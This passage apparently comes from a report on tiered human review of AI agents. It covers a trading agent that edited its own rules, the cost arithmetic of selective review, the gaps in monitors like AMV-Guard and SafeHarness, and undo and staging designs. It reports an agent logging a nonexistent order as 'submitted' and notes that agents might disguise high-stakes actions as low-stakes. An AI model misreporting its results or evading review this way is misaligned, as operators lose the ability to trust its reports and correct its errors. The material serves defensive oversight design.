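In the first two and a half weeks, the agent proposed six changes to its own rules. All six passed the coded checks, but the operator approved four and rejected two over a disagreement about the market that no coded rule could settle. In the next five weeks, 56 changes took effect automatically, and the coded checks rejected none.

The operator later removed 11 of the 19 rules the agent had added in the second period, after a median of eight days. Human review may still have taken place, only later. The removals don't prove that the 11 rules were wrong, because the operator sometimes restructured strategies for other reasons. The two periods also had different market conditions, and Zhang was the only operator. The trial shows that a person can catch problems coded checks miss, but it can't show which policy was safer.

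AllPath also produced a false success that none of these checks caught. The broker's system returned a success code without an order number, and AllPath recorded the order as "submitted". AllPath used up five single-use rules on trades that didn't exist. The operator found the error by reading the journal. The software had checked that each order was allowed but hadn't confirmed that it existed. AllPath now treats a response without an order number as an error.

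### Objections to tiering

The most obvious objection to these policies is that somebody may misjudge the stakes. AMV-Guard, for example, can only check the premises it lists. On tools like those in its training data, it found every important premise and allowed no harm. In unfamiliar domains, it found 92% of them and allowed harm in 15% of cases.

The risk of misjudging stakes is still not a good reason to review every action the same way. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions a month. An error would lose $10,000 in 100 of them and $50 in each of the rest. In both groups, 5% go wrong, and a $4 human review catches 80% of the errors before any damage. Reviewing only the 100 high-stakes actions prevents $40,000 in losses for $400, a net benefit of $39,600. Reviewing everything prevents $59,800 in losses but costs $40,000, a net benefit of $19,800. Selective review would have to miss half of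 the high-stakes actions before its net benefit fell that low. Reviewers may also do worse with 10,000 cases than with 100, which would further favor selective review.

This calculation assumes that the actions the system misses are no riskier than the others. That won't be true if an agent or an attacker can make a high-stakes action look low-stakes. An operator should therefore grade actions by facts the agent can't change, such as the amount and the recipient, and give the full review to a random sample of the actions graded low-stakes.

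Another objection is that many small actions can add up to a large loss. AMV-Guard evaluates each action separately, so it doesn't address this. SafeHarness partly addresses it by sending all further calls to the model judge if more than 30% of the last 20 actions triggered a warning. This can catch a series of suspicious actions, but a long series of small payments that each look normal would trigger no warnings.

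AllPath limits the size of each order, the number of trades per day and the total value of its options. If the account falls too far below its peak, the agent's changes to its rules need human approval again until a person resets the system. The account never fell that far, so the trial didn't test this protection. Limits on total money also miss some kinds of repetition. In one night, the agent added the same type of exit rule to four strategies, and the operator removed all four rules eight days later. A limit on how many strategies one decision can change would have been more relevant.

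Human review also takes time. AllPath's operator took a median of 8.8 hours to decide on a change to the trading rules, and the slowest decision took more than three days because it fell over a weekend. Automatic changes took about two minutes. A night's delay matters little for a long-term strategy, but it could make a stop-loss order useless. AllPath therefore lets those orders run with only coded limits, even though each one moves money. The choice of tier should account for the harm a delay could do as well as the harm an error could do.

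### Lowering the stakes instead

An operator can sometimes make an action less dangerous instead of checking it more, for instance by setting a spending limit. In the earlier cost example, an undetected false claim costs $200, a caught one costs $20 to repair, and catching false claims saves $8.10 per claim checked. If a spending limit reduces the largest loss to $50, the saving falls to $1.35 per claim checked, so the operator can check less.

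Cheap undo has the opposite effect, making it more worthwhile to look for errors. If repairing an error cost $150 instead of $20, the check would save only $2.25 per claim, because catching the error would achieve less. Undo can't replace checking, since an unnoticed error stays in place however easy it would be to reverse. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) makes a related argument for checking before an action. A mistaken refusal is visible and the agent can try again, while later tests and reviews may never catch a silent error.

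Undo is also hard to build for actions that affect the outside world. *Revisable by Design* (2026) notes that software can always restore an agent's own context to an earlier state but can only partly reverse the agent's effects on its surroundings. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with persistent memory, found some form of rollback in only 27, and found reversal of payments or other external effects in even fewer.

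Restoring an earlier state can cause new errors. If an agent sends a payment and the system then returns the agent to a point before the payment, the agent may send it again. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* therefore advises retrying only if there is evidence that the action didn't happen or if repeating it would have no further effect. The system also has to record which actions it has already sent out. *AgentRewind* (2026) keeps a memory of earlier attempts when it restores the agent and its environment, so that the agent can use what it learned.

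For actions that can't be reversed directly, some systems plan a compensating action, such as canceling a booking. Planarian, a system reviewed in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, records compensating actions as the agent works and runs them if it has to undo earlier steps. This works only if a suitable action exists and succeeds. *POLAR* (2026) derives the recovery steps before the agent acts, so whoever approves the action can see how to reverse it. A reviewer who finds no workable steps has a good reason to treat the action as high-stakes.

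Staging is often a better option when an action can't be undone. Cordon, another system in the same review, lets an agent work on a separate copy of the data and queues its outgoing actions until they pass a check. This means the check can cover the finished work before anything leaves the system.

A shop could hold its agent's refunds for an hour before sending them to the payment company, so that a program could compare the whole queue with the orders. This could reveal duplicates or a sudden rise in the total, which checking each refund alone would miss. Customers already wait days for a refund, so the extra hour would matter little to them. But the agent could truthfully report only that the refund was scheduled, and somebody would still need to check that the payment went out.
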